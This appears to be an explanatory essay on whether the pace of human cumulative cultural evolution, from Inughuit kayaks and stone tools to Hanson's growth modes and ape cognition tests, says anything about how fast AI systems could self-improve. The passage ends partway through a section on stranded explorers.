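# What the pace of human cultural evolution implies for how fast AI systems could self-improve

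## What cumulative culture and fast takeoff mean

Cumulative cultural evolution is the build-up of knowledge and techniques over generations until they exceed what one individual could invent alone. Anthropologists and biologists use the idea to explain how humans came to live in almost every land habitat on Earth with comparatively little genetic change. People who study artificial intelligence use the same history to think about how quickly AI might improve if AI systems begin to do AI research. Nobody knows how quickly that would happen, and human history is one of the few cases in which a new way of accumulating knowledge overtook an older, slower one. Some writers take it as evidence that AI could move far beyond human ability within months. Others think it shows a gain that comes only once, or obstacles that AI research will also meet. How well human history supports either view depends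 partly on how the terms are defined.

### Cumulative culture

The kayak is a good example of a technology that no individual could reinvent. The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, of northwest Greenland descend from people who hunted from kayaks, but at some point they stopped building them. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) recounts that explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears), although the streams were full of char. The Inughuit remembered that these tools existed but could not work out how to make them. Around 1862 a small party of Inuit arrived from Baffin Island, in Canada, and taught them. The kayaks they then built were broad like those of Baffin Island, rather than slender like those of West Greenland, which suggests that they copied their teachers' design.

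Sources disagree about when the loss happened. Boyd and his co-authors connect it to an epidemic in the 1820s that killed the older, more knowledgeable members of the group. But Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow (2018), in *Introducing the North Water*, report that kayaks, bows and leisters were already gone when Europeans first met the Inughuit in the late 1810s, and *Life around the North Water ecosystem* puts the end of kayak-building well before the nineteenth century, after a period of isolation and a shrinking population. The earlier date makes the epidemic an unlikely cause. It also means the group went without kayaks for much longer than the 40 years that Boyd and his co-authors allow, which strengthens their main point. A shortage of wood may have contributed, but it cannot explain everything, because the newcomers also taught the Inughuit to build snow houses with long, heat-saving entrance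 tunnels, which need only snow.

Individual learning, or asocial learning, means acquiring knowledge through one's own trial, observation or reasoning. Social learning means acquiring it from others through imitation, teaching or language. Boyd and colleagues illustrate the difference with two expeditions to King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a millennium. Sir John Franklin's ships became trapped in the ice there in 1846. His men had a large library and about two years to learn to live off the land, but all of them died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived. The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had over a hundred men to feed and Amundsen only a handful, and lead from tinned food may have weakened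 Franklin's crews. Even so, the intelligence and strong motive of Franklin's men did not make up for their lack of instruction.

Social learning is common among animals. Young whales, apes, birds and fish learn foraging techniques, songs or migration routes from others, and *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (Whiten, Biro and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that some insects do too. For culture to be cumulative, *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) sets four conditions: an individual or group changes a behaviour, others learn the change socially, the change improves performance, and these steps repeat to produce further improvements. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but this does not meet the last condition because no meerkat then refines the habit.

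Homing pigeons do meet all four. In one experiment, researchers had a pair of birds fly home repeatedly, then kept replacing the more experienced bird with a naive one. Over five "generations", the routes grew shorter than those of single birds or unchanged pairs. But the pigeons were improving only their route, which could get no shorter than the most direct way home.

Bumblebees are a counterexample to the idea that only humans can learn from others what they could never discover alone. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a puzzle box in which a bee had to push a blue tab, for no reward, before it could push a red tab that uncovered sugar water. Bees from three colonies had access to the closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours in total, and none opened one. Yet 5 of 15 bees that foraged alongside a trained demonstrator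 learned to do it. Human trainers had taught the demonstrators the solution by placing a temporary reward under the blue tab, so the experiment showed that bees can acquire complex knowledge from others, but not that they can build on it. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that neither accumulation nor faithful copying is unique to humans. They argue that human culture is distinctive because it has no fixed end point. This property matters most for a comparison with AI, since it is already clear that a machine can improve at one task up to a ceiling.

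The pace of accumulation depends on how many people share knowledge, how faithfully they copy it, and how often they improve it. The effective population size is the number of people who actually learn from one another, which can be far smaller than the population of a species or a nation. For example, an explorer counted about 140 Inughuit in the 1850s, who had had no contact with anyone else for generations. A larger and better-connected population produces more variants, gives each learner more people to copy, and is less likely to lose a skill by accident, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

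A larger number of learners can partly make up for poor transmission fidelity, the accuracy with which a learner reproduces what the source knows. Suppose that each young person has a one in ten chance of mastering the whole craft of kayak-building. In a generation of ten learners, the chance that none of them masters it is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. With a hundred learners, it is about 1 in 38,000. Culture accumulates only if improvements, whether from reasoning or lucky mistakes, outpace such losses. A population can therefore fail to progress either because it never improves what it copies or because it copies so badly that it loses as much in each generation as it gains.

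### Takeoff and recursive self-improvement

In discussions of AI, takeoff is the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* lists his three classes: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Many writers now use "fast" more loosely, and here it means a takeoff that lasts months or less.

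The usual proposed cause of a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which are then better at that research. People have long used computers to design better computers, but doing so did not make the human designers more intelligent. In recursive self-improvement, the designer improves along with the product. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate between two AI safety researchers with opposing views of takeoff, Yudkowsky argued that people have no experience of anything like this. No human has had access to their own source code or been able to make copies of themselves to experiment on.

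The definition of recursive self-improvement does not require each generation to arrive faster than the last. Suppose the first AI systems that can build their own successors take a year to do it. If each generation then takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations fits into two years. But research problems may get harder as the easy ones run out. If the added difficulty outweighs the added skill, each generation takes longer to build, even though each system is better than the one before.

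### Speed and discontinuity

AI takeoff can be fast without being discontinuous. Progress is discontinuous if it breaks from its own earlier trend, so that a single step brings what would otherwise have taken many years. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about the researcher Tom Davidson's forecasting model, illustrates the difference with Mount Everest, whose face is very steep but still continuous, since points a millimetre apart are at almost the same height. In Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year, without a jump at any point.

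A discontinuity can also happen without a takeoff. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, broke the earlier trend in computer Go but did not change the course of the world economy.

Whether progress looks continuous also depends on what one measures. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which physicists built in Chicago. They assembled it gradually, but an hour before it went critical, the nearly finished pile still could not sustain a reaction. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his view that progress may look smooth in retrospect to people who know which quantity to plot, even if it did not look smooth at the time. A claim that AI progress will be continuous therefore has little content unless it specifies the quantity.

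Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, measured takeoff speed by world economic output. He counted a takeoff as slow if output completes a doubling over some four-year interval before the first one-year doubling begins. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. He expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the best version, so somebody will build it earlier, and a slightly worse version of extremely capable AI would already transform the economy.

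Whether a takeoff is fast or slow depends more on whether growth passes through intermediate stages than on calendar time. It is slow if successive doublings of the economy take eight, four, two and one years, and fast if an economy that has never doubled in less than a decade suddenly doubles in a year.

"Slow" in this sense is still very fast by historical standards. The world economy now grows by roughly 3 percent a year, and at that rate it takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, which the world as a whole has never come close to sustaining. The one-year doubling, which requires 100 percent growth, could follow immediately, so the whole sequence might take less than a decade. Bostrom would have called many such takeoffs moderate, since his own "slow" category covers takeoffs that last decades or centuries.

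A takeoff that failed Christiano's test would be even more unusual. AI Impacts searched estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC for any doubling that wasn't preceded by one taking at most four times as long. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. Estimates for such early periods are sparse, so these two cases are weak evidence in either direction, but the absence of later cases is better supported.

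Economic output is an imperfect measure of what AI can do. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using it this way, and Yudkowsky gave a reason in the 2021 exchange. He argued that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add little to output. He thought growth could stay near its usual rate until AI could bypass such obstacles altogether, and then the world would change almost at once. Christiano's test would classify that as a fast takeoff even if the underlying technology had improved smoothly for years, because it measures AI's effect on the economy rather than the pace of AI research.

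### Two readings of human history

People draw opposite conclusions about takeoff from the same human past. One is that some minds can suddenly become far more capable than others. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain technology that humans have, but far less than 10 percent of the impact on their environment. If a modest change to an ape's brain produced that gap, a modest change to an AI system might produce another, without a long intermediate period in which slightly weaker systems had slightly smaller effects.

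The other conclusion is that progress runs into limits that no individual mind can remove. Henrich (2018), in *The Secret of Our Success*, attributes human achievement more to "collective brains", groups of people who learn from one another over generations, than to innate intelligence. On this reading, the Inughuit lacked a larger population to learn from, not intelligence or need. A cleverer individual would still need time to absorb what others had found out, test new ideas against the world and pass the results on. Accumulated knowledge may also become harder to acquire as it becomes more complex, a possibility that *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* models.

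An older dispute about human evolution underlies these conclusions. The psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker hold that humans prospered through "improvisational intelligence", the ability to reason about cause and effect and solve new problems within a lifetime, with learning from others as an important supplement. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich agree that people are probably better reasoners than chimpanzees, but deny that this is enough to explain human success. Researchers have not settled how much cumulative culture depends on causal reasoning and how much on copying whatever works.

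Resolving that dispute would not be enough to determine how fast AI could improve. Someone who credits culture with nearly everything may still expect a fast takeoff, because they think AI systems could share what they learn far more widely and exactly than people ever have. Someone who credits the individual brain may expect a slow takeoff if they think each further gain in intelligence is harder to find than the last.

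## How fast human culture has changed

Arguments about takeoff often assume that culture evolves faster than genes, but nobody tested this systematically until 2012. One difficulty is deciding what to measure. Researchers have tracked the dimensions of artefacts, the number of steps needed to make a tool, and the size of the world economy, and the pace of change looks different on each.

### Artefacts and animals

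Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in human technologies with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. Most of the technologies came from North American archaeology. They included the length of stone projectile points, the thickness of pottery, the depth of pit houses and the diameter of clay pipe stems. For each one, Perreault took the average measurement at two dates and expressed the change in darwins, a unit that biologists use for living and fossil animals:

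rate = (ln x₂ − ln x₁) / Δt

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two averages and Δt is the time between them in millions of years. One darwin is a change by a factor of e, about 2.72, in a million years. Because the formula uses logarithms, a pot wall that thickens from 5 to 6 millimetres has the same rate of change as a house that lengthens from 5 to 6 metres over the same period.

The technologies averaged 4,709 darwins and the animals 3,187, but those averages are misleading because a measured rate depends on the time between measurements. Suppose potters make their walls 10 percent thicker over ten years, then return to the old thickness over the next ten. An archaeologist comparing samples from the start and the tenth year would calculate a rate of about 9,500 darwins, while one comparing samples from the start and the twentieth year would calculate zero. Practical limits also lower the rates measured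 over long intervals, because an arrowhead can only get so long before it stops working, however much time passes.

Perreault found that measured rates of change were lower over longer intervals for both artefacts and animals, so he fitted a line to each group and compared them at equal intervals. Over about a month, both typically changed by 1 percent. Over a year, artefacts changed by 2.2 percent and animals by about 1.5 percent, and over a thousand years, artefacts changed by 42 percent and animals by 6 percent. Artefacts therefore changed faster than animals, and the gap widened over longer intervals.

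The same effect makes it harder to tell whether culture has accelerated. Archaeologists usually have to measure older periods over longer intervals, which lowers the rates they find. Perreault concluded that this explains at least part of the apparent speed-up towards the present.

He also calculated change per generation, using 20 years for humans and leaving out fossils, whose generation times are uncertain. Culture was faster at every interval. His fitted estimates imply that it was roughly 35 to 40 times faster, mostly because human generations are long. Culture lets a slow-breeding species change at a pace that only short-lived species can reach through genes.

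These figures probably understate fast cultural change. When a pottery style changes abruptly, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the residents changed their habits or other people replaced them, so such cases tend to drop out of the data. A more basic limitation for a comparison with AI is that a darwin measures change whether or not it is an improvement, so a shift to longer arrowheads counts even if they killed no more deer.

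A later study, *The pace of modern culture* (2020) by Ben Lambert and colleagues, seemed to contradict Perreault. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, it measured changes in 17,094 songs from the American charts between 1960 and 2010, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels, and 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal*. The traits it tracked, such as loud guitars, engine power and article topics, changed at about the same rate as traits in Darwin's finches, two species of moth and a snail.

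The choice of animals explains much of the disagreement. Biologists had studied these species in the hope of seeing them evolve within decades, and Lambert's team thought they evolved at close to the maximum speed for animals. They also breed about once a year. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault replied that culture should be compared with an animal that lives as long as a human. Armand Leroi, one of Lambert's co-authors, agreed that even the slowest of their cultural objects evolved faster than human biology. But he defended the comparison, arguing that musicians take about a year to write and release songs inspired by earlier ones, so a song also has a "generation" of about a year.

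The two studies conflict less than the headlines suggested, because Perreault himself found that artefacts changed only 1.5 times as fast as animals over a one-year interval. The studies also used different units. Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn’t evolving that quickly* reports that Lambert's team used haldanes, which express change relative to the variation already present in a population. Pop songs differ greatly from one another in any given year, so even a noticeable shift in the average may be small in haldanes.

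Lambert's team had no data on computers or phones, which Leroi expected would have proved to evolve very fast. Their choice of traits also matters. Medical journals still cover many of the topics they covered fifty years ago, although treatments have improved a great deal, so a measure of what doctors write about will miss much of what they have learned.

### Three million years of tools

The complexity of tools is closer to what cumulative culture means, and the record of stone tools goes back more than three million years. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates that the Oldowan, an early toolkit of simple flakes and the stones they came from, began between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. If the calculation includes the finds from Lomekwi, in Kenya, hominins (humans and their extinct relatives) may have flaked stone as early as 3.89 million years ago.

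Human culture then changed very little for a very long time. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault (2024) counted the steps in making stone tools from the past 3.3 million years (summarised in ASU News, *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution*, 2024). To find out how complex a tool can get without cumulative culture, they also counted the steps in tools made by chimpanzees and other primates, by people with no experience of working stone, and by random flaking.

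Until about 1.8 million years ago, hominins' tools took one to six steps to make, within the range of those baselines. From then until about 600,000 years ago, they took four to seven, at or slightly above the baseline. After that, the range quickly widened to between 5 and 18. In two examples Scientific American gives from the study, a flake made in Ethiopia 2.6 million years ago took three steps, and a blade made in Finland about 10,000 years ago took 19.

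Paige and Perreault concluded that cumulative culture began around 600,000 years ago, possibly before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives a compatible range of 750,000 to 125,000 years ago, because tools from that period, some with stone parts glued or bound to a handle, are very hard to learn to make by observation alone. The true date could be earlier, because techniques for working wood or hide leave few traces. Novice stoneworkers today also have larger brains than early hominins had, so their tools may overstate what early hominins could make without cumulative culture.

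Repeated loss of stone toolmaking skills does not seem to explain the earlier stasis. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between dated Oldowan sites in Africa long enough to suggest such a loss. But a continuous record cannot show that each generation learned from the last. If untrained people can make comparable tools, early hominins might have reinvented them many times.

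*Homo sapiens* appeared roughly 300,000 years ago. Farming began a little over 10,000 years ago, writing about 5,000 years ago, and industrialisation about 250 years ago. Our species therefore lived entirely by hunting and gathering for more than 95 percent of its existence. The shrinking gaps between these dates are only weak evidence that cultural change has accelerated, because whoever compiles such a list chooses what counts as a milestone and knows more about recent history. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes a related problem in the archaeological record. Long quiet periods separate apparent "cultural explosions", but a closer look at a quiet period often reveals smaller bursts within it, so how sudden a change looks depends partly on how detailed the record is.

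### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) tried to quantify this history using estimates of world product, the total value of what people produce, going back two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the early figures are based on population estimates and the assumption that most people lived close to subsistence.

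Hanson modelled history as a sequence of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. On this model, a new mode is present long before anyone could notice it, as a tiny part of the economy that grows faster than the rest. Eventually it becomes the largest part, and the whole economy then grows at its pace. The version of May 2000 combines an old mode x and a new mode y with the formula

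C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

The exponent a sets how abrupt the change is. A large value makes the economy switch sharply from one mode to the other, and a value near zero makes the change very gradual. Hanson's best fit gave 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. It produced these modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became dominant | Doublings of world product |
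|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The date for industry is so late because the fitted transition is slow. A simpler model that adds the modes together needed four modes, with doubling times of about 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years.

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming it would be faster than industry by about as much as earlier modes had been faster than their predecessors. Those factors ranged from about 150 to 240, which gave a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In a later article, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he used an industrial doubling time of 15 years and past accelerations of 60 and 250 times, and forecast a doubling time of a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. The forecast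 of a week to a month fits only with the six-year doubling time in his earlier paper.

Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and predicting how much the economy would grow by 2000. The simpler model predicted growth by a factor of 35, close to the actual 37. His preferred model predicted only 22, mainly because it put the transition to industry about 40 years too late. For the years since 2000, though, it predicted growth that was too fast. In that model, the two growth modes reach equal size in 2020, so the economy should then have been growing at the average of their rates and doubling about every 12 or 13 years. The latest doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*).

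His estimates of when the next mode will arrive are weaker still. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, its successor would have appeared by 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting doublings give dates between 2067 and 2120.

The main objection is that there have been only two transitions between economies. Hanson obtained a third acceleration factor by comparing hunting with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, but he acknowledged that brain size is not obviously comparable with economic output. In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky considers the extrapolation a reasonable best guess but sees no strong reason why growth modes should follow a regular pattern. Hanson was also cautious, writing in the abstract of his final version only that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time measured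 in days.

Poor data make the problem worse. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson had just two population estimates: about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. His population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a widely used set that Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. Garfinkel concluded that growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence this was part of a longer trend.

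With data this sparse, very different models can fit. Roodman described the same history as continuous acceleration, with no separate modes, by making the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × yᴮ

Here y is world product and s is a constant. When B is zero, growth is exponential. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 percent. If B is above zero, output reaches infinity at a finite date, and the median date in his model is 2047. He reads this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest, not as a literal prediction.

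A similar extrapolation has already failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has since slowed to about 1 percent a year instead of continuing to speed up.

Roodman's model uses fewer parameters than Hanson's, which counts in its favour because extra parameters improve the fit of almost any curve. But when Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than the model predicted. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, he accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that those episodes are over.

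Growth within an era may also not be exponential. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found that productivity in modern economies tends to rise by similar amounts in each period instead of by similar percentages. Their measure excludes growth in labour and capital, so the finding does not directly contradict Hanson's figures for total output. But if productivity grows additively, it has no constant doubling time to compare with that of another era.

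### Acquiring knowledge and passing it on

Comparisons between culture and genes often confuse how quickly a system acquires new adaptations with how quickly it passes on the ones it has. The Inughuit relearned how to build kayaks from a single party of visitors, but the visitors' ancestors took many generations to develop them. Similarly, the human brain took millions of years to evolve, but each child inherits the genes for it at conception.

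Culture looks far faster than genes if we compare the years a child spends at school with the time it took the brain to evolve, but slower if we compare the gradual improvement of stone tools with the moment of conception. Each comparison is between the time one system takes to acquire new information and the time the other takes to pass it on.

Culture acquires new traits faster than genes do, by a modest margin for arrowheads over a year and a much larger one over a thousand years. The comparison is less one-sided for transmission. A child receives a full set of genes at once but needs many years to absorb even part of a culture. However, a useful technique can spread among unrelated adults within a season, while genes pass only from parents to children. Perreault's rates reflect both acquisition and transmission, since the average arrowhead gets longer when somebody invents a longer one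 and when the neighbours copy it.

AI systems can pass on what they have learned almost at once, because a computer can copy a trained model exactly. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson expected companies to train a few machines intensively and then make many copies of the best. How quickly those copies discover anything new, however, depends on how fast they can do research.

### What a comparison with AI can use

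No unit of capability applies to both human culture and AI. Darwins measure the dimensions of objects, Paige and Perreault counted steps in making tools, and world product adds up the value of goods and services. A language model's score on a mathematics test cannot be converted into any of these, so it makes little sense to ask how many years of human cultural evolution equal one year of AI progress.

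Ratios of doubling times have no units, so they can be compared across different measures. In Hanson's preferred fit, output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting. If some measure of AI progress doubled every year when humans did the research and every month once AI systems did it, the acceleration would be twelvefold, which is large but far smaller than the one Hanson attributes to farming. The measure must be able to keep doubling, which rules out a test score with a maximum of 100 percent.

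The estimated acceleration from farming to industry depends on the doubling time assumed for industrial output. It is about 60-fold if output doubles every 15 years and about 140-fold if it doubles every 6.3 years. Different parts of an economy can also grow at very different speeds. Hanson notes that from about 1750 the number of scientific journals doubled every 15 years, while world output took around a century to double. Journals were therefore growing at close to the modern economic pace long before the economy as a whole was.

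Economic doubling times also don't measure gains in researchers' intelligence, the change that matters most for recursive self-improvement. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) distinguishes a faster economy from an intelligence explosion, in which smarter minds design still smarter ones. He points out that the economy in Hanson's model, which is run by simulated human brains, could double in months without containing anyone more intelligent than a human. The historical ratios likewise come from a time when researchers' intelligence stayed much the same.

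## The argument from apes to humans to machines

Writers on takeoff who want evidence about what happens when minds themselves improve look further back than economic history, to the time when humans diverged from other apes. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Humans diverged from other apes recently, by evolutionary standards.
2. The biological changes since then were modest: a brain about four times as large, with better wiring.
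3. Those changes produced an enormous gain in power over the world.
4. AI development resembles human evolution in the ways that matter.
5. Therefore, modest changes to an AI system could bring enormous gains quickly.

Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about six million years ago, and animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years. These dates are not seriously disputed, but it is harder to say what "modest" means. Yudkowsky, who has developed the argument at most length, rejects the idea that one more quadrupling of a system's computing power, which is routine in AI, might produce a similar leap. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, he argues, so if scaling up an ape brain were enough to make a human, the change would probably have taken much less time. He infers that most of the difference lies in the brain's "algorithms", meaning how it processes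 information. Nobody knows how many changes to these algorithms there were, or what would count as an equivalent change to an AI system.

Nobody doubts that humans have far more power than chimpanzees, either. But people dispute whether that power came from better individual brains, as the third premise assumes, or from culture. Christiano and the AI researcher Quintin Pope have focused instead on the fourth premise, the comparison with AI development.

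### What brain growth implies

The argument would fail if intelligence had sharply diminishing returns, so that each further gain took far more resources than the last. Yudkowsky thinks the growth of our ancestors' brains is evidence against this. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, which could otherwise go to, say, the immune system. If a little more energy did more for survival and reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, natural selection would tend to favor smaller brains until extra energy was equally useful in both.

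Now suppose that a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with 19 percent of the body's energy. If more thinking would be of little use, the brain should shrink and the body should use less energy. Yudkowsky compares this to someone whose rooms are already bright enough and who spends less on lighting when given more efficient bulbs. But someone who wants brighter rooms may end up spending more, because each unit of light is now cheaper, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Our ancestors' brains became more efficient and still grew, which implies that extra brain tissue still produced useful thinking, and that the extra thinking still helped them survive and reproduce.

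The fossil record also rules out some pessimistic models. The human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and it would have to be far larger if every small step in intelligence required multiplying the hardware. Later steps also do not seem to have been much slower than earlier ones. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus*, an earlier hominin with a small brain, to *Homo erectus*. Natural selection made this progress through random mutation, without foresight. Yudkowsky therefore expects AI systems that can deliberately redesign themselves to do much better, and to improve faster over time.

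He concedes that this reasoning provides almost no numbers. It suggests that returns were not falling sharply, but doesn't show how much more intelligent an animal becomes if its brain doubles in size with the same wiring. Brain growth depended both on how much thinking extra tissue produced and on how many surviving children that thinking led to, and we cannot separate the two using fossils. More intelligence doesn't always lead to more children. The mathematician John von Neumann, for example, was one of the most brilliant people of his century and had only one child.

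Yudkowsky is also unsure why brains did not grow further. Difficult births may have limited the size of babies' heads, but Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do today, so the limit was probably not absolute. He concludes that selection for larger brains has not been strong in recent human evolution, and allows that returns may have levelled off. This concession matters because an argument about AI systems that surpass humans depends on returns at and above the human level, not at the level of *Australopithecus*.

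The record is harder to interpret for two other reasons. Selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, so progress could have stayed steady even as further gains became harder. People could also only find themselves on a planet where intelligent life evolved, however unlikely that was, so its evolution here is weak evidence that it was easy.

Culture may also explain why human brains grew. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, argues that brains expanded over the past two million years because our ancestors had more and more to learn from one another. On his account, a larger brain became more valuable because there was more knowledge to store, whether or not its wiring had improved. Henrich thinks cumulative culture began well over a million years ago, but Paige and Perreault's study of stone tools put the start at around 600,000 years ago, when brains had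 already grown a good deal. If the later date is right, something else must explain the earlier growth.

### Children and apes on the same tests

If culture produced most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, the gap does not show what better individual minds could achieve. The cultural intelligence hypothesis is the view that humans outperform other apes mainly because they learn better from others, and only secondarily because they reason better alone. The rival view is that humans have greater general intelligence, including better memory, faster learning and sounder inference.

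Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested the two views against each other in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but were years away from school. If humans have more general intelligence, the children should have done better than the apes on both the physical and social tasks. If the cultural hypothesis is right, they should have done much better on the social tasks but only about as well on the physical ones.

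The physical tasks included keeping track of a reward under a moving cup, choosing the larger of two amounts, and working out from a noise where food was hidden. In the social tasks, participants had to follow someone's gaze, for example, or solve a problem after watching a demonstration. "Theory of mind" here means understanding what someone else sees or intends. The average percentages of correct responses were:

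| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The pattern is what the cultural hypothesis predicts, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that bonobos have since produced similar results. But some of the averages depend heavily on a few trials. Children and chimpanzees tied on causality, for instance, only because of one task, in which each participant had a single chance to use a stick to pull in a reward. In that task, 23 percent of the children succeeded, compared with 74 percent of the chimpanzees. The children did better on all three other causality tasks, averaging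 80 percent to the chimpanzees' 63.

Herrmann and colleagues acknowledged another possible explanation, which is that humans may be unusually good at reasoning about hidden causes of every kind, including the intentions behind other people's behaviour. That would be an advantage in individual reasoning, though the researchers suspected it first evolved for understanding other people.

About two-thirds of the gap on social tasks comes from social learning, which the researchers measured with just three trials. Without it, the children would have averaged just under 70 percent and the chimpanzees just under 50. Social learning is the ability that matters most to the cultural hypothesis, so its large share of the gap is not a flaw in itself, but the most striking result depends largely on three trials.

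Guessing may also have obscured differences on the physical tasks. Participants could get nine of the ten physical tasks right by luck, but only two of the six social ones. In a two-choice test, an animal that knows half the answers and guesses the rest will score about 75 percent, while one that knows none and guesses them all will score about 50 percent. The measured gap is then about 25 points, half the real one.

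Lemur scores help show how sensitive the tests are. Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020) gave the same tasks to three lemur species. Grey mouse lemurs have brains less than a two-hundredth the size of a chimpanzee's, yet they scored 64 percent on quantities, close to the chimpanzees' 68. *The lemur baseline* suggests that the quantity and causality tasks might not vary enough to reveal real differences. If so, a tie between children and chimpanzees on those tasks is weak evidence that they reason equally well. The spatial tasks were more informative, because chimpanzees clearly beat all three lemur species on them and still only tied with the children.

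The children may have had an advantage on the social tasks because a human ran every test. Herrmann's team replied that earlier studies using the same social tasks had found no significant difference between human partners and partners of the animal's own species. Tomasello and Moll (2010) add in *The Gap is Social* that the children were, if anything, shyer than the apes. The objection is still plausible for social learning. Fichtel and colleagues point out that great apes copied a human demonstrator better than monkeys or lemurs did, so being closely related to the demonstrator may help. The task also required shaking a tube or pushing a stick into it, which is difficult for animals with less nimble hands.

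Age is a more basic limitation. The children were two and a half, while the chimpanzees averaged ten years old. Testing children before they start school excludes the effects of formal education, but it cannot show how much of an adult's superior reasoning comes from culture and how much from a brain that keeps developing. Nor can it establish Tomasello and Moll's claim that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would differ little from an ape in its thinking, because the children tested had grown up among other people.

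### What stranded explorers can show

Stories of lost explorers provide evidence about adults. Besides Franklin's expedition, Henrich describes a party of 27 Americans under Lieutenant Isaac Strain, who set out in 1854 to find a canal route across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama. They were experienced frontiersmen, but they ignored the advice of the local Cuna people and soon ran out of food. When their fishhook broke, they could not make the hooks, spears, weirs or canoes that the Cuna used every day. They poisoned themselves with unfamiliar plants and animals, including a toad. When the party split up, the groups fired guns to signal each other, but the high-pitched sound did not carry through the forest. The Cuna used drums, whose low notes travel further.

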